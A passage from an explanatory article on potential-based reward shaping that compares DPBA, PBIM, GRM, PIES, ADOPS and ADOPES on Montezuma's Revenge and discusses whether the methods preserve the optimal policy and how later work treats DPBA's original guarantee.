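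GRM worked better with shorter delays, so the main comparison used a delay of one step. It still scored significantly lower than uncorrected RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031).

PIES did well at first, then declined as its coefficient approached zero at the halfway point of training, and never recovered. Its final score was lower than uncorrected RND's, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). In an extended abstract with the same title, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that PIES can preserve the optimal policy or benefit from intrinsic motivation, "but not both simultaneously."

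This experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It used a single schedule and a modified method, which the paper calls an extension of PIES. The original PIES only biases the choice of action, but here the fading coefficient multiplied the extra reward itself, so the agent's policy had to adapt to a changing reward. The decline shows that this agent still needed its novelty reward halfway through training, and it is a fair warning about fading schedules in games this hard, but it doesn't show how the original algorithm would have done.

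ADOPS and both versions of ADOPES outscored PIES by a wide margin (p below 0.0001 for each). They also scored higher on average than uncorrected RND, but the paper reports a significant difference only for standard ADOPES, at p = 0.038. Because three versions of the method were compared, one result at that level is modest evidence. A version of ADOPES that started with half the usual extra reward learned faster than the others. Forbes and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual amount is too high, and that PIES did well early on because its fading coefficient happened to pass through better values.

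The points measured in the experiment support the claim that ADOPS interferes less with exploration than the older methods do. It is hard to check whether an agent's policy in this game is optimal, so the claim that ADOPS preserves the optimal policy rests on the proof and its assumptions.

### How much of the advice reaches the agent

DPBA was meant to give the agent the advisor's own reward on every step. No method can do that in general and also protect the optimal policy, so each later method changes the reward in some cases. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the advisor gives a reward of 1 on each of ten steps, with the agent taking the best action each time. Under PBIM, the agent receives 1 nine times and then −15.8. Under GRM with a one-step delay, it receives 1, then −0.11 eight times, then −1.11. Under ADOPS, once the value estimates are accurate, it receives 1 every time. If the advice is bad,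 ADOPS withholds as much of the reward as it must to protect the optimal policy.

In theory, ADOPS comes closest to the 2015 aim. But all of these experiments used novelty rewards rather than an outside advisor, and none included DPBA or its corrected version. A novelty reward gives vague guidance almost everywhere, while an advisor's reward can be precise and consistently wrong. ADOPS would need accurate task values to detect such bad advice, and an agent misled by the advice may be slow to collect the experience it needs to learn those values.

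### How later researchers treat DPBA

The three papers credit DPBA with an idea they build on. Forbes and colleagues call it the first method that automatically converts a user's reward function to potential-based form. In their comparison of earlier work, only DPBA and PBIM do this. They also accept that DPBA's guarantee is false.

All of these papers come from one laboratory, so they can't show whether researchers elsewhere still rely on the 2015 claim. Anyone who learned the method from the original paper, or from the applications that followed in 2015 and 2016, would find the guarantee stated without qualification.

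Bahrpeyma's survey, whose literature search ran until August 2026, groups methods by what they do to the task's reward. Some add a changing term to it, some replace it, some redistribute it over time, and some leave it alone and influence the agent in another way, such as through its choice of actions. By these definitions, DPBA is one of the methods that add a term, and the original PIES is one of those that leave the reward alone. The survey applies policy-invariance results only to the methods that add a term, and it warns that adding a changing term does not by itself preserve the optimal policy. It assigns no class of shaping guarantee to methods that leave the reward alone. The version of PIES used for Montezuma's Revenge added a reward multiplied by a fading coefficient, so it belongs in the same group as DPBA.
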